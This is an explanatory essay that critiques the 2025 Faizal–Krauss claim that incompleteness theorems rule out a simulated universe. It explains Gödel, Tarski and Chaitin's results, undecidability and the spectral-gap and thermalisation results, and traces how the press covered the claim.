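# The Faizal–Krauss argument that the universe cannot be simulated

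## The paper, its reception and the theorems it uses

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that our universe is a computation running on somebody's machine. In 2025 four researchers argued that logic alone rules it out. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, hold that theorems which Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin proved about the limits of formal reasoning also limit physics, so that no computer could ever reproduce the whole of it. Their argument has five steps:

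1. A theory of everything (a single theory from which all physical phenomena would follow) has to include quantum gravity, and quantum gravity is a formal system: a set of axioms with mechanical rules for drawing consequences from them.
2. Every consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic is incomplete. Some truths escape its proofs.
3. A complete and consistent description of reality therefore needs something that no algorithm supplies, which the authors call "non-algorithmic understanding".
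4. Any simulation is algorithmic.
5. So the universe is not a simulation.

A theory of quantum gravity would join quantum mechanics to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, but nobody has a finished version. Faizal and his co-authors start from singularities, the points inside black holes and at the big bang where general relativity breaks down. They take this breakdown as a sign that spacetime emerges from something deeper, as it does in string theory and loop quantum gravity, the two best-known candidates for a theory of quantum gravity. Laws that produce spacetime cannot exist within it, so the authors picture them as axioms from which an algorithm derives the universe. They call this system the algorithmic core, and for step 3 they extend it into a "meta-theory" by adding a truth predicate and a rule of inference that no algorithm can carry out.

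### From specialist papers to headlines

Most of these ideas had appeared a year earlier. *Consequences of Gödel Theorems on Third Quantized Theories* (Faizal, Shabir and Khan, 2024) wrote out axioms for string field theory and for group field theory, a relative of loop quantum gravity, and concluded that Gödel's theorems apply to both. It placed the axioms in a "Platonic realm" outside spacetime, together with an algorithm that turns them into a universe. Since the algorithm cannot reach every truth, the paper also placed a non-algorithmic understanding in this realm, and suggested that it may be more fundamental than the axioms or the algorithm. *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything* (2024), by the same three physicists, followed a few months later. It proposed ten axioms for any theory of everything, including completeness, and argued that such a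 theory could not define truth within itself.

Krauss and Marino joined for *Quantum gravity cannot be both consistent and complete* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025), an essay written for the Gravity Research Foundation's 2025 awards. The essay added Chaitin's theorem to the other two and introduced the meta-theory, but did not mention simulation. It had a fifth author, Behnam Pourhassan of Damghan University in Iran.

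Damghan University also publishes the *Journal of Holography Applications in Physics*, where the other four (without Pourhassan) published the paper on simulation, *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. The journal received it on 6 June 2025 and accepted it eleven days later, on 17 June. The journal's web page lists it as a letter and gives 18 June as the revision date. The letter is twelve pages long, including references. It discusses simulation only in the last sentence of the abstract and two paragraphs near the end.

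On 30 October 2025 UBC Okanagan, where Faizal is an adjunct professor, published a press release titled *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation*. The university said the team had "mathematically proven" that a simulated universe is impossible, and that the work "provides a definitive answer".

The confidence of UBC Okanagan's press release comes from the letter itself, in which Faizal and colleagues write that the universe is "definitely not a simulation" and that the hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". But the release omitted the letter's assumptions and qualifications. In the abstract, Faizal and colleagues derive the conclusion from their "framework". In the body, they acknowledge that no fully consistent theory of quantum gravity exists and that treating a candidate theory as a formal system is an assumption. They also write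 that their analysis "suggests" a non-computational content in physical reality. The release presented quantum gravity as "today's cutting-edge theory", named Gödel but neither Tarski nor Chaitin, and left out the truth predicate on which the meta-theory rests. It also used the phrase "Platonic realm", which appears in the 2024 papers but not in the letter.

Coverage mostly followed the press release. Daily Hive's *No red pill* (2025), published the same day, repeated long stretches of it but wrote only that the study "claims" impossibility. Other outlets presented the impossibility as proven. Mind Matters' *Physicists* quoted two headlines from that November: ScienceAlert's "Physicists Just Ruled Out The Universe Being a Simulation" and ScienceDaily's "Physicists prove the Universe isn't a simulation after all". The reporter who wrote The Debrief's *Scientists Say They Have Proof the Universe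 Isn't a Simulation* had plainly read the letter, since he quoted its passages on the truth predicate, but he still called it a "rigorous mathematical argument".

The claim was still circulating in 2026. In July, LampLighter (2026), a user of the link-sharing site Drudge Retort, shared a Computerworld article in *Scientists* reporting that a simulated universe is "not mathematically possible", with the caveat that believers in a virtual world would probably question this. In September, the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы (Open Systems), in *Ученые* (2026), repeated the claim but said the question remains open. It suggested that defenders of the hypothesis could reply that a simulated universe need not be fully computable to the beings inside it, or that its makers might use physics that goes beyond familiar algorithms. Specialists had also objected by then. Redden (2025), in *Provability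 vs. Execution*, argued that the theorems limit what one can prove about a process, not whether a machine can run it, and the journal published an exchange of letters.

Something similar had happened in 2017. Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017), in *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, studied quantum Monte Carlo, a technique that uses random sampling to calculate the behaviour of quantum systems on ordinary computers. The technique needs probabilities, but for some systems it produces negative numbers, which cannot be sampled from. They showed that in certain systems no local change of description removes the problem. In *We're not living in a simulation, scientists confirm*, written for the news agency UPI, Hays (2017) took this to mean that nobody could build a computer big enough to simulate the universe.

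The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already answered the first such stories in a blog post, *Because you asked*. He pointed out that the physicists had claimed nothing of the kind, and that there were four gaps between their result and the headlines. They had examined one family of algorithms, not all possible ones. Nobody had proved that ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum ones efficiently, though most computer scientists believed it. Even if someone proved it, the simulators could use a quantum computer. If they had only an ordinary one, they could let it run for a trillion years to produce one second of our experience.

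That last reply works because the 2017 result was about speed. Faizal and his co-authors instead claim, in the paper itself, that no computer could simulate the universe however long it ran, so their argument depends entirely on the theorems.

### Formal systems, machines and four theorems

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms written in that language, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules, so someone could check it line by line without understanding it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition and multiplication, and one of its axioms is that zero is not the next number after anything.

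In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that models a clerk calculating by fixed rules. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions. For each internal state and each symbol the head may read, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The machine may halt or run forever. Given enough time, it can do whatever an ordinary computer can do, and by the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis it can carry out any algorithm. It can, for example, print all the theorems of a formal system one after another, by checking every finite list of sentences in turn and printing the last sentence of each list that is a valid proof.

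Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it five years later, concerns any formal system F that meets three conditions: F is consistent (it never proves both a sentence and its negation), an algorithm can recognise its axioms, and it can carry out a modest amount of arithmetic with addition and multiplication. For every such F there is a sentence G in its language with

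F ⊬ G and F ⊬ ¬G,

where ⊬ means "does not prove" and ¬ means "not". The conditions matter. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is consistent and complete. So is the system that takes every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, but no algorithm can recognise those axioms.

Gödel's proof begins by turning sentences into numbers. Give the symbol "0" the code 1 and the symbol "=" the code 2, and the sentence "0=0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Claims about proofs then become claims about numbers, which F can express. In particular it can express "x is the number of a sentence that F proves", written Prov(x). Gödel then constructed a sentence G for which F proves

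G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝),

with ⌜G⌝ standing for the number of G. So G holds exactly when F has no proof of it. Suppose F did prove G. F could check that proof and would therefore prove Prov(⌜G⌝), which amounts to ¬G, and F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, and G is true. To show that F does not prove ¬G either, Gödel needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency, and Rosser got rid of it by using a more elaborate sentence.

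UBC Okanagan illustrated Gödel's first incompleteness theorem with the sentence "This true statement is not provable", which omits the formal system in which the statement is unprovable. The theorem gives a sentence G that a formal system F cannot prove. A system that adds G to F's axioms proves G in one line, but has an unprovable sentence of its own.

The second theorem is about consistency. Let Con(F) be the arithmetical sentence which expresses that F never proves a contradiction. If F meets the conditions above and has enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, then

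F ⊬ Con(F).

This is because F can formalize the proof of the previous theorem and so prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do. Another system may well prove F's consistency, as standard set theory does for Peano arithmetic.

Tarski's theorem concerns truth rather than proof. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) states that the set of Gödel numbers of true arithmetical sentences is not arithmetical, which means that no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic applies to exactly those numbers. If there were one, Gödel's construction would yield a liar sentence L, equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝), that is true exactly when it is not. *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective* (2018) gives a different proof. It lists all the sets of numbers that formulas of arithmetic can define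 as D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. A formula for truth would let one define the set of every number b that does not belong to D_b, but that set differs from every set on the list, so no formula of arithmetic can define it.

Gödel's first theorem follows from Tarski's, at least for systems that prove only truths. Arithmetic can define provability in F but not truth, so some arithmetical truths are not provable in F. Tarski's limit, like the one on proving consistency, is relative. A language cannot define its own truth, but a richer language can define it, as the language of set theory does for arithmetic.

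Chaitin's theorem needs one more notion. The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string of digits s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints s. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, since there are too few short programs to go round: fewer than one string in a thousand has a complexity more than ten bits below its own length. Chaitin proved that for every formal system F of the kind Gödel considered there is a constant c such that, for n greater than c, F proves no statement of the form

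K(s) ≥ n.

All but finitely many strings do have a complexity above c. F cannot prove this of a single one of them.

To see why, imagine a program that searches through the proofs of F until it finds one of "K(s) ≥ n" for some s, then prints s. The program consists of the number n and a fixed amount of search code. Writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. It would therefore print a string that F proves no program shorter than n bits can print.

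Chaitin's theorem limits what F can prove about the complexity of strings. Faizal and colleagues instead write that any sentence whose own complexity exceeds the constant is undecidable in F. This is false, because for a very complex string s, the sentence "s = s" is about as complex as s, yet any system with the usual rules for "=" proves it.

The argument uses the word "undecidable" in two senses. Logicians often apply it to a single sentence that a given system can neither prove nor refute, such as G, though "unprovable" is the safer word for this. In computer science, an undecidable problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. If an algorithm could always tell, one could write a program that applies the algorithm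 to its own text and does the opposite of the prediction, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". The prediction would be wrong, so no such algorithm exists. Redden gives a more visual example, Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down.

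A single question is never undecidable in this sense. If the question is whether a particular program halts, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Undecidability also differs from unprovability, because a sentence is unprovable only in a particular system, whereas no algorithm at all can correctly answer every case of an undecidable problem.

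The two senses of "undecidable", one for sentences and one for problems, are connected. Suppose a system proves only truths and an algorithm can recognise its axioms. If the system settled every question of the form "does this program halt?", a machine could solve the halting problem by searching through the system's proofs. No algorithm can solve that problem, so every such system leaves at least one of these questions unsettled. But one unprovable sentence does not make a problem undecidable. Faizal and colleagues use the sense for sentences when they call very complex sentences undecidable in the algorithmic core. They use the sense for problems when they cite a proof that no algorithm can tell for every quantum system of many particles whether it will settle into thermal equilibrium.

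## Whether incompleteness makes physics non-algorithmic

Gödel's theorems concern formal systems, so they bear on physics only if physics can take that form. Faizal and colleagues write quantum gravity as

F_QG = {L_QG, Σ_QG, R_alg},

which is their algorithmic core. L_QG is a first-order language, which means that its phrases "for all" and "there is" range over individual objects. It has symbols for quantum states, fields, curvature and causal relations. Σ_QG is the set of axioms, which state the fundamental physical principles, and R_alg consists of the standard rules of logic, which a machine can apply. Spacetime is not among the basic terms, because the theory has to derive it.

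An acceptable core must meet four requirements:

1. Its axioms are finite in number, or at least an algorithm can list them.
2. It can express the natural numbers and their basic operations.
3. It is consistent.
4. It is empirically complete: it predicts all physical phenomena, from the Planck scale (about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect the ordinary picture of spacetime to fail) up to the whole cosmos, and it removes the singularities.

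The first three are roughly Gödel's conditions. As evidence of consistency, Faizal and colleagues point out that string theory and loop quantum gravity are free of anomalies. An anomaly is a symmetry of a classical theory that breaks down in the quantum version, and some anomalies make the quantum version useless. The absence of anomalies is a good sign, but it does not prove that a set of axioms never leads to a contradiction.

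The arithmetic requirement is more contentious. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (2019) describes an old dispute about it. One side argues that physics uses mathematics, that mathematics rests on arithmetic, and that Gödel's theorem therefore applies to physics. The other side replies that physics uses mathematics to which the theorem does not apply, such as geometry. Euclidean geometry is complete, as Barrow notes in *Gödel and Physics*, and so is arithmetic with multiplication but no addition.

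Faizal and colleagues justify the requirement by the need to reproduce physicists' calculations, but calculating takes less than they assume. Gödel's theorem needs a theory that can express claims about all numbers, and a pocket calculator can compute 7 × 8 without being able to express any such claim. Still, a rich physical theory probably can express them. If it has real numbers and the sine function, it can pick out the whole numbers as the points x where sin(πx) = 0. So the requirement is reasonable, though it has little to do with gravity. In *The Universe is No Simulation*, a Physics Forums discussion of the letter started by fresh_42, one participant remarked that the same argument would work for a theory of packing a lunchbox.

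If a core meets the first three requirements, it leaves some true sentence unproved, and it can neither prove its own consistency nor define truth for its own language. Even Redden, who rejects the conclusion about simulation, grants that the core is incomplete. But the limits on proving consistency and defining truth are not defects in a theory of physics. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency, so such a proof would not show that the system is consistent. And Maxwell's equations predict the behaviour of light without defining "true sentence of electromagnetism". Whether the core's incompleteness matters for physics depends on which truths it leaves unproved.

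### From numbers to black holes

Faizal and colleagues define the true sentences of the core as

True(F_QG) = {φ ∈ L_QG : ℕ ⊨ φ},

that is, as the sentences φ that hold in the natural numbers. This does not fit their language. The natural numbers contain no fields and no curvature, so "the curvature here is positive" is neither true nor false of them. The definition works only for arithmetical sentences, and the truth that escapes the core is therefore an arithmetical one. It could be, for instance, the claim that some particular polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers.

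They then infer from Gödel's first theorem that the core's theorems are only a part of these truths. This inference requires more than the core's consistency. As Feferman (2006) points out in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, a consistent system may prove false sentences, in which case not all of its theorems are among the truths.

Faizal and colleagues move from incompleteness to physics in a single sentence, where they write that Gödel sentences "correspond to empirically meaningful facts", such as specific black-hole microstates. A microstate is one of the many exact microscopic arrangements that would look like the same black hole from outside. They do not derive this correspondence in the letter. Nor do they translate any microstate into an arithmetical sentence or show that the core can neither prove nor disprove such a sentence.

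There is also a more ordinary reason, unrelated to Gödel's theorems, why a theory might not determine which microstate a black hole is in. Kiefer (2024), in *Gödel’s Undecidability Theorems and the Search for a Theory of Everything*, recalls Eugene Wigner's point that the laws of nature leave initial conditions open. To calculate where the Moon was on New Year's Day 1900, we need an observation as well as Newton's laws. A theory of quantum gravity would presumably need similar information about how the black hole formed.

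The fourth requirement, that a core predict all physical phenomena, makes the missing derivation more serious, because anything such a core leaves unproved is not a physical phenomenon. Faizal and colleagues could reply that no core meets all four requirements, which is in effect what they want to show. But to show it they need an unprovable sentence about something physical, and the one they get from Gödel's theorem is about numbers.

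Others had already applied Gödel's theorem to physics. The letter's acknowledgements cite Stephen Hawking's discussion of Gödel and the end of physics as its motivation. In 2004 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that the laws of physics are a finite set of rules that include the rules of mathematics, so Gödel's theorem applies to them and physics is inexhaustible. The logician Solomon Feferman replied in The New York Review of Books that such a system would leave some propositions of higher arithmetic undecided but that its specifically physical laws could still be complete, and Dyson thanked him for the explanation.

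In his 2006 lecture, Feferman quoted another logician, Torkel Franzén, who said the incompleteness theorem does not rule out "a complete theory of stars, ghosts and cats", as long as the theory's claims about them can't be interpreted as claims about natural numbers.

That proviso matters because some physical claims encode claims about numbers. Imagine a computer with unlimited memory that searches the core's proofs for a contradiction and rings a bell if it finds one. If the core is consistent, the bell never rings, but the core cannot prove this, since doing so would amount to proving its own consistency. This is a far better candidate for an unprovable physical fact than a microstate. Yet the core can still prove what the computer will be doing at noon on any given day, and fails only to prove the general statement that the bell will not ring on any day.

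Two contributors to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics drew much the same distinction in 2008, after another member asked whether Gödel's theorem should alarm physicists seeking a theory of everything. Kreinovich (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, replied that the theorem does apply but that physicists want to predict particular events. They are happy if Newton's theory gives the position of every planet at any future moment, even if it leaves open the more general question of whether, for every moment t, there is a later moment at which the Moon is exactly 250,000 km from where the Earth was at t.

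In the same thread, Chow (2008) asked what kind of completeness a theory of everything ought to have. He imagined a computer searching for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and a bomb that would blow up the world if the search succeeded. Physical theories at the time could not predict whether the bomb would go off, and Chow doubted that this should worry a physicist. The theories lacked a mathematical result that a new law of physics would not have supplied.

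A larger system can settle a sentence that a smaller one cannot prove, as the logician Rachael Alvir stresses in an interview for Wolchover (2026), *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* The larger system can be just as mechanical as the first. Each truth that the core misses is therefore provable in some algorithmic theory, although no single one proves them all. "Non-algorithmic understanding" is necessary only if one insists that a single theory must prove every truth, including every truth of arithmetic.

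Kiefer, a physicist at the University of Cologne, also thinks that Gödel's work matters to physics, but his conclusion is much more limited. He asks whether physicists could ever know that a theory is final, meaning that no deeper principles explain its own. Most candidates for a final theory treat spacetime as a continuum, with as many points as there are real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kiefer also cites undecidable problems about infinitely large quantum systems. He concludes that we can never decide whether a theory is final unless spacetime is discrete and the world has only finitely many degrees of freedom, or independent ways it can vary.

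Even this may be too strong. Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to the standard axioms does not let them prove any new sentence of arithmetic, so it is hard to see how a calculable prediction would depend on the hypothesis. But Kiefer does not claim that nature does anything an algorithm cannot. His way out also looks fairly open on the assumptions of his more radical colleagues, since Faizal, Shabir and Khan (2025) argue in *Application of Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem to Quantum Gravity* that every approach to quantum gravity leads to a smallest possible length.

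### Complexity is not a barrier to description

In the letter on simulation, Faizal and colleagues apply Chaitin's theorem to physics through the complexity of physical states. They write that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable in the core, and suggest that the detailed structure of black-hole microstates may therefore lie beyond algorithmic derivation. The premise misreads the theorem, since "s = s" is provable however complex the string s is. Calude and Jürgensen make the same point with "n + 1 = 1 + n" in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* Every formal system proves sentences above any given complexity, because it proves infinitely many sentences and only finitely many lie below that complexity. Calude and Jürgensen do establish a bound on theorems for another measure, complexity minus length, but the letter uses ordinary complexity.

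Chaitin may have encouraged the mistake by later popularising his theorem with the slogan that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. The theorem in *Computational Complexity and Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem* (Chaitin 1971) covers only statements that a string's complexity exceeds some number. *On Interpreting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen 1998) quotes the slogan and shows that the constant in the theorem does not measure the strength of a theory. The constant depends on how the possible programs are numbered, and for any formal system there is an acceptable numbering that makes it zero. It is therefore not a physical limit that an experiment could reach.

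Three months of revision were not needed to find the correct version, since Faizal and Shabir had published it themselves.

 The preprint of the letter by Faizal and colleagues, dated 20 September 2025 and so three months younger than the accepted version, still contains the false claim. In the paper on Chaitin's theorem, by contrast, Faizal and colleagues write

∀s ∀n (QG ⊢ K(s) ≥ n ⟹ n ≤ c_QG),

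where QG is a formal theory of quantum gravity and c_QG is its constant. In words, if the theory proves that a string has complexity at least n, then n is no greater than the constant. This is correct.

The three authors go wrong when they apply it to an imagined detector that records a gravitational wave. The wave's complexity is 10⁷ bits, while c_QG is 10⁶ bits. They write that the difference of nine million bits quantifies the theory's failure to capture the details of the wave. But the theory fails only to prove that the signal's complexity exceeds a million bits. The signal can still be described, because ten million bits is a little over a megabyte, and a program that contains the recording can print all of it. They also concede that "virtually all verified predictions in physics" come from ordinary computable calculations. They place the non-computable remainder at the Planck scale,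 and this argument about complexity is their main support for it.

### The truth predicate

To make up for what the core cannot prove, Faizal and colleagues add a predicate T(x), which marks sentences as true, and obtain the meta-theory

M_ToE = {L_QG ∪ {T}, Σ_QG ∪ Σ_T, R_alg ∪ R_nonalg}.

Σ_T is a set of axioms about T that no algorithm can list. If T(⌜φ⌝) is one of these axioms, φ is "T-true", and the rule R_nonalg allows one to conclude φ. The letter imposes four conditions:

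- S1, soundness: every T-true sentence holds in every model of the core.
- S2, reflective completeness: if the core proves φ, then Σ_T contains φ → T(⌜φ⌝).
- S3, closure: if φ → ψ and φ are both T-true, so is ψ.
- S4, trans-algorithmicity: no algorithm can list the T-true sentences, and their complexity has no upper limit.

Faizal and colleagues write that, with these properties, T certifies every Gödel sentence of the core and can single out microstates that no algorithm could find.

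S1 makes this impossible. A model of a theory is any structure that satisfies all its axioms, and most theories have many. In his 1929 doctoral thesis, before the incompleteness theorems, Gödel proved that if a sentence holds in every model of a first-order theory, the theory proves it. This completeness theorem does not conflict with the incompleteness theorems, because a Gödel sentence is true of the ordinary natural numbers but false in some other models, whose "numbers" include extra ones that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

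Suppose that G, a Gödel sentence of the core, is T-true. Then G holds in every model of the core by S1, so the core proves G by the completeness theorem. But a consistent core does not prove G, so G is not T-true.

The same reasoning applies to every sentence the core does not prove, so none of them is T-true. The name of S2 suggests that every theorem of the core is meant to be T-true. If so, the T-true sentences are exactly the theorems. A machine can list the theorems, which contradicts S4, so no predicate can then meet all four conditions. This follows from the letter's definitions and Gödel's completeness theorem, without any assumption about physics.

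The natural repair is to change S1 to require T-true sentences to hold in one intended model rather than in every model. For arithmetic, the intended model would be the ordinary natural numbers, and for physics, whatever structure correctly describes our universe. If T marks all the truths of that model, it certifies G, and no algorithm can list the T-true sentences. Faizal and colleagues may have had this in mind, since they also write that T certifies truth at the level of "the underlying mathematical structure".

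But a predicate like T exists for any subject that includes enough arithmetic. Set theorists can define truth in the natural numbers, and no algorithm can list all those truths, yet this doesn't mean that everyday sums require something beyond algorithms. To conclude that physics is non-algorithmic, one would have to show that the outcome of some physical process depends on T in a way that no algorithm can reproduce.

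Faizal and colleagues argue by analogy that nature would actualize T, since it "actualized" the curved geometry of general relativity and the gauge theories of particle physics. However, physicists accepted curved geometry because general relativity's predictions, such as those about Mercury's orbit, agreed with observation. The letter derives no such prediction from M_ToE.

They also argue that physics already contains evidence for T, namely properties whose truth value no algorithm can determine. No single property of one system is like this, since only infinite families of questions can be undecidable. They cite an argument about human minds by John Lucas and Roger Penrose as evidence that somebody can grasp truths beyond formal proof.

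Finally, they appeal to the principle of sufficient reason, that every fact has an adequate explanation. They argue that a truth the core cannot prove must have another kind of reason, which T models. But T only marks sentences as true. Saying that the sentence describing a black hole's state is true does not explain why the black hole is in that state.

Smith and Stocks (2026) make a similar complaint in *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism*, an essay on the website Against Professional Philosophy. They accept that an algorithmic theory of quantum gravity would be incomplete, but object that the letter does not explain what non-algorithmic understanding is, how it works or how anyone gains access to it. They compare it to the élan vital, the life force that vitalists invoked when they could not explain living things. They also warn that defenders of a theory could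 use it to avoid refutation by calling any failure non-algorithmic. They think physicists should stop demanding completeness and keep improving partial theories, as they always have.

Smith and Stocks concede too much when they allow that black-hole microstates may be undecidable in principle. Faizal and colleagues assert this but never derive it. Without a derivation, Faizal and colleagues have established incompleteness only in the core's arithmetic, and they have not demonstrated a gap in physics for T to fill.

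## Whether a computer can run a world with undecidable questions

The case against simulation depends on the claim by Faizal and colleagues that an algorithm can at best emulate the algorithmic core and would leave out the further truths marked by the predicate T. They conclude that any simulation would lack part of the universe.

Suppose that T can be repaired so that it marks every truth about the universe, including those the core cannot prove. The simulation hypothesis requires only that a program run a world in which these truths hold, not that it print them. In a weather simulation, for example, a storm may reach the coast on Tuesday although no line of the program states or proves that it will. No program can print all the truths of arithmetic without also printing falsehoods, but a simulation does not have to print them.

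Redden bases his objection on the same difference. He distinguishes "epistemic incompleteness", a limit on what one can prove within a formal system, from "ontological incompleteness", a limit on what the system can compute or produce. He argues that the theorems establish only the first. A computer obtains the next state of a world by applying the laws of physics to its present state, and it does not have to settle every question about the world's future first.

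Others soon made similar objections. In *Universe can't be a simulation?*, Denkenberger (2025) asked an online forum about the claimed proof. One member replied that the argument would apply equally to Conway's Game of Life, which computers simulate easily. Another shared a comment from a Reddit group about bad mathematics, where a user had asked why the simulating computer could not produce a random value when it met an undecidable statement. But a computer that only applies the rules of a world does not need this workaround, because it never has to evaluate such a statement unless one of the rules depends on it.

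### Running what no algorithm can decide

The Game of Life takes place on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all the cells change together by two rules:

- A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise it switches off.
- A cell that is off switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

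A blinker starts as a horizontal row of three cells that are on. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it switches off. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they switch on. No other cell has exactly three, so the row is now vertical. The second step makes it horizontal again in the same way, and the blinker alternates between the two forever.

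Other patterns are much harder to predict. Some can act as a general-purpose computer, and one can design such a pattern to wipe itself out if its program halts and to survive if it doesn't. An algorithm that could tell for every starting pattern whether it eventually dies out would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Yet a laptop with enough memory can run any finite pattern, because each step only involves counting neighbours. If the pattern dies out, the laptop will eventually show an empty grid. If it survives for ever, the laptop can keep running it, even though there may be no way to confirm that it will never die out.

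The rules of the Game of Life, together with ordinary arithmetic, make a formal system to which Gödel's theorem applies. One could add a predicate T to mark the truths about Life that this system cannot prove. By the letter's reasoning, no algorithm could then reproduce Life.

A second example involves a single unprovable sentence. The computer described earlier, which lists the core's theorems in search of a contradiction, can be set to halt when it finds one instead of ringing a bell. If the core is consistent, the machine never halts, but the core cannot prove this. Each step is still routine, since the machine only checks whether a list of sentences is a valid proof and compares the result with the theorems it already has.

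If our universe contained this machine, a simulation of the universe would contain it too. The simulated machine would also never halt, however long the simulation ran and whether or not anyone proved it, even though this is supposedly one of the truths that the simulation omits. Such a machine need not be very complicated. Shiraishi and Matsumoto (2021), in *Undecidability in quantum thermalization*, mention one with only 748 internal states that halts if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is inconsistent.

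Faizal and colleagues could object that both examples assume time already exists. In their picture the core derives spacetime, so at the deepest level there is no time in which anything could run. But a computer need not work through a simulated world's events in order. If the core derives spacetime and what happens in it, a computer can obtain the events by listing the derivations. Ruling this out would require a particular event that the core does not derive, and Gödel's theorem does not provide one.

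### Undecidable questions about matter

Faizal and colleagues call a physical property that no algorithm can determine a "concrete witness" to T in nature. One of their main examples is the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a material from its lowest-energy state (the ground state) to the next one.

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, considered square grids of L × L quantum particles in which each particle interacts only with its nearest neighbours and the interactions are the same everywhere. As L grows without limit, a gapped material has a single ground state, and the gap between its energy and the next energy level stays above some fixed positive value. In a gapless material, the levels above the ground state merge into a continuum. The three proved that no algorithm can decide, for every description of the interactions, whether the material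 is gapped or gapless, even if it is certain to be one or the other.

The proof encodes the halting problem in a material. For each whole number n, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf constructed interactions whose numerical values contain the binary digits of n. These interactions favour states that record the whole history of a computation. In this computation, a quantum routine reads n from the interactions, then a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine, runs on n. Further interactions force a pattern of squares of ever larger sizes, each holding a copy of the computation with as much tape as fits.

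If the machine halts on n, every square large enough for it to halt in adds a small amount of energy, and the total grows without limit as the grid grows. A separate state with zero energy and no computation then becomes the ground state, with a gap of at least 1 above it. If the machine never halts, the squares never add this energy, and the material is gapless.

The result depends on the grid being infinite. For a finite grid, the possible energies are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, and a computer can calculate them to any required precision. Aaronson made this point in *Ask an unbounded question, get an uncomputable answer* when the result appeared in *Nature*. He noted that everything becomes computable once the grid's side length L is fixed, so the theorem does not suggest that nature can compute more than a Turing machine can. The calculation may still be impractical. If each particle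 has d basic states, the matrix has d^(L²) rows. Aaronson guessed that the construction needs a d of at least tens of thousands, so the matrix for even a 10 × 10 grid would have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ rows.

Some of these materials also look gapless as a finite grid grows, until a gap of 1 suddenly appears at a certain size. Cubitt and colleagues showed that no algorithm can calculate this threshold from the interactions in every case, so physicists cannot always extrapolate from small samples to large ones. But a simulator would not need to extrapolate. It would calculate the material's behaviour at its actual size, so the gap would appear if the grid were large enough.

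Cubitt and colleagues described their models as "highly artificial" and did not know whether the result would still hold if the interactions changed slightly. They also left open whether it holds for one-dimensional chains of particles, but *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) later showed that it does.

The result on thermalisation, the process by which a system settles into thermal equilibrium, matters more to the letter because its authors expect smooth spacetime to emerge through such a process. Shiraishi and Matsumoto encoded a Turing machine in the interactions of a chain of quantum particles. If the machine halts, a second machine starts flipping the states of most of the chain, which changes the long-run average of a measurable quantity. Whether this average reaches its equilibrium value therefore depends on whether the first machine halts. The question is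 undecidable in the limit where first the time and then the length of the chain go to infinity.

Faizal and colleagues infer that every route from Planck-scale physics to smooth spacetime must contain steps beyond algorithmic control. This doesn't follow, because a problem can be undecidable in general even if many of its cases are easy to decide. Shiraishi and Matsumoto themselves note that physicists may still prove that specific systems do or do not thermalise.

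Whether a quantity settles at a given value is decidable for finite systems, but still hard to determine. Devulapalli, Mooney and Watson (2025), in *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems*, showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, but probably not in a reasonable time, even on a quantum computer. Matsumoto (2025), in *More on Intractability of Thermalization*, found that the problem for finite chains is either PSPACE-complete or needs exponentially more memory, depending on how one defines the size of the input. Devulapalli and colleagues also showed that a quantum computer can efficiently determine whether a system thermalises within a reasonable time. They point out that we have access only to finite systems, in laboratories and in nature more generally.

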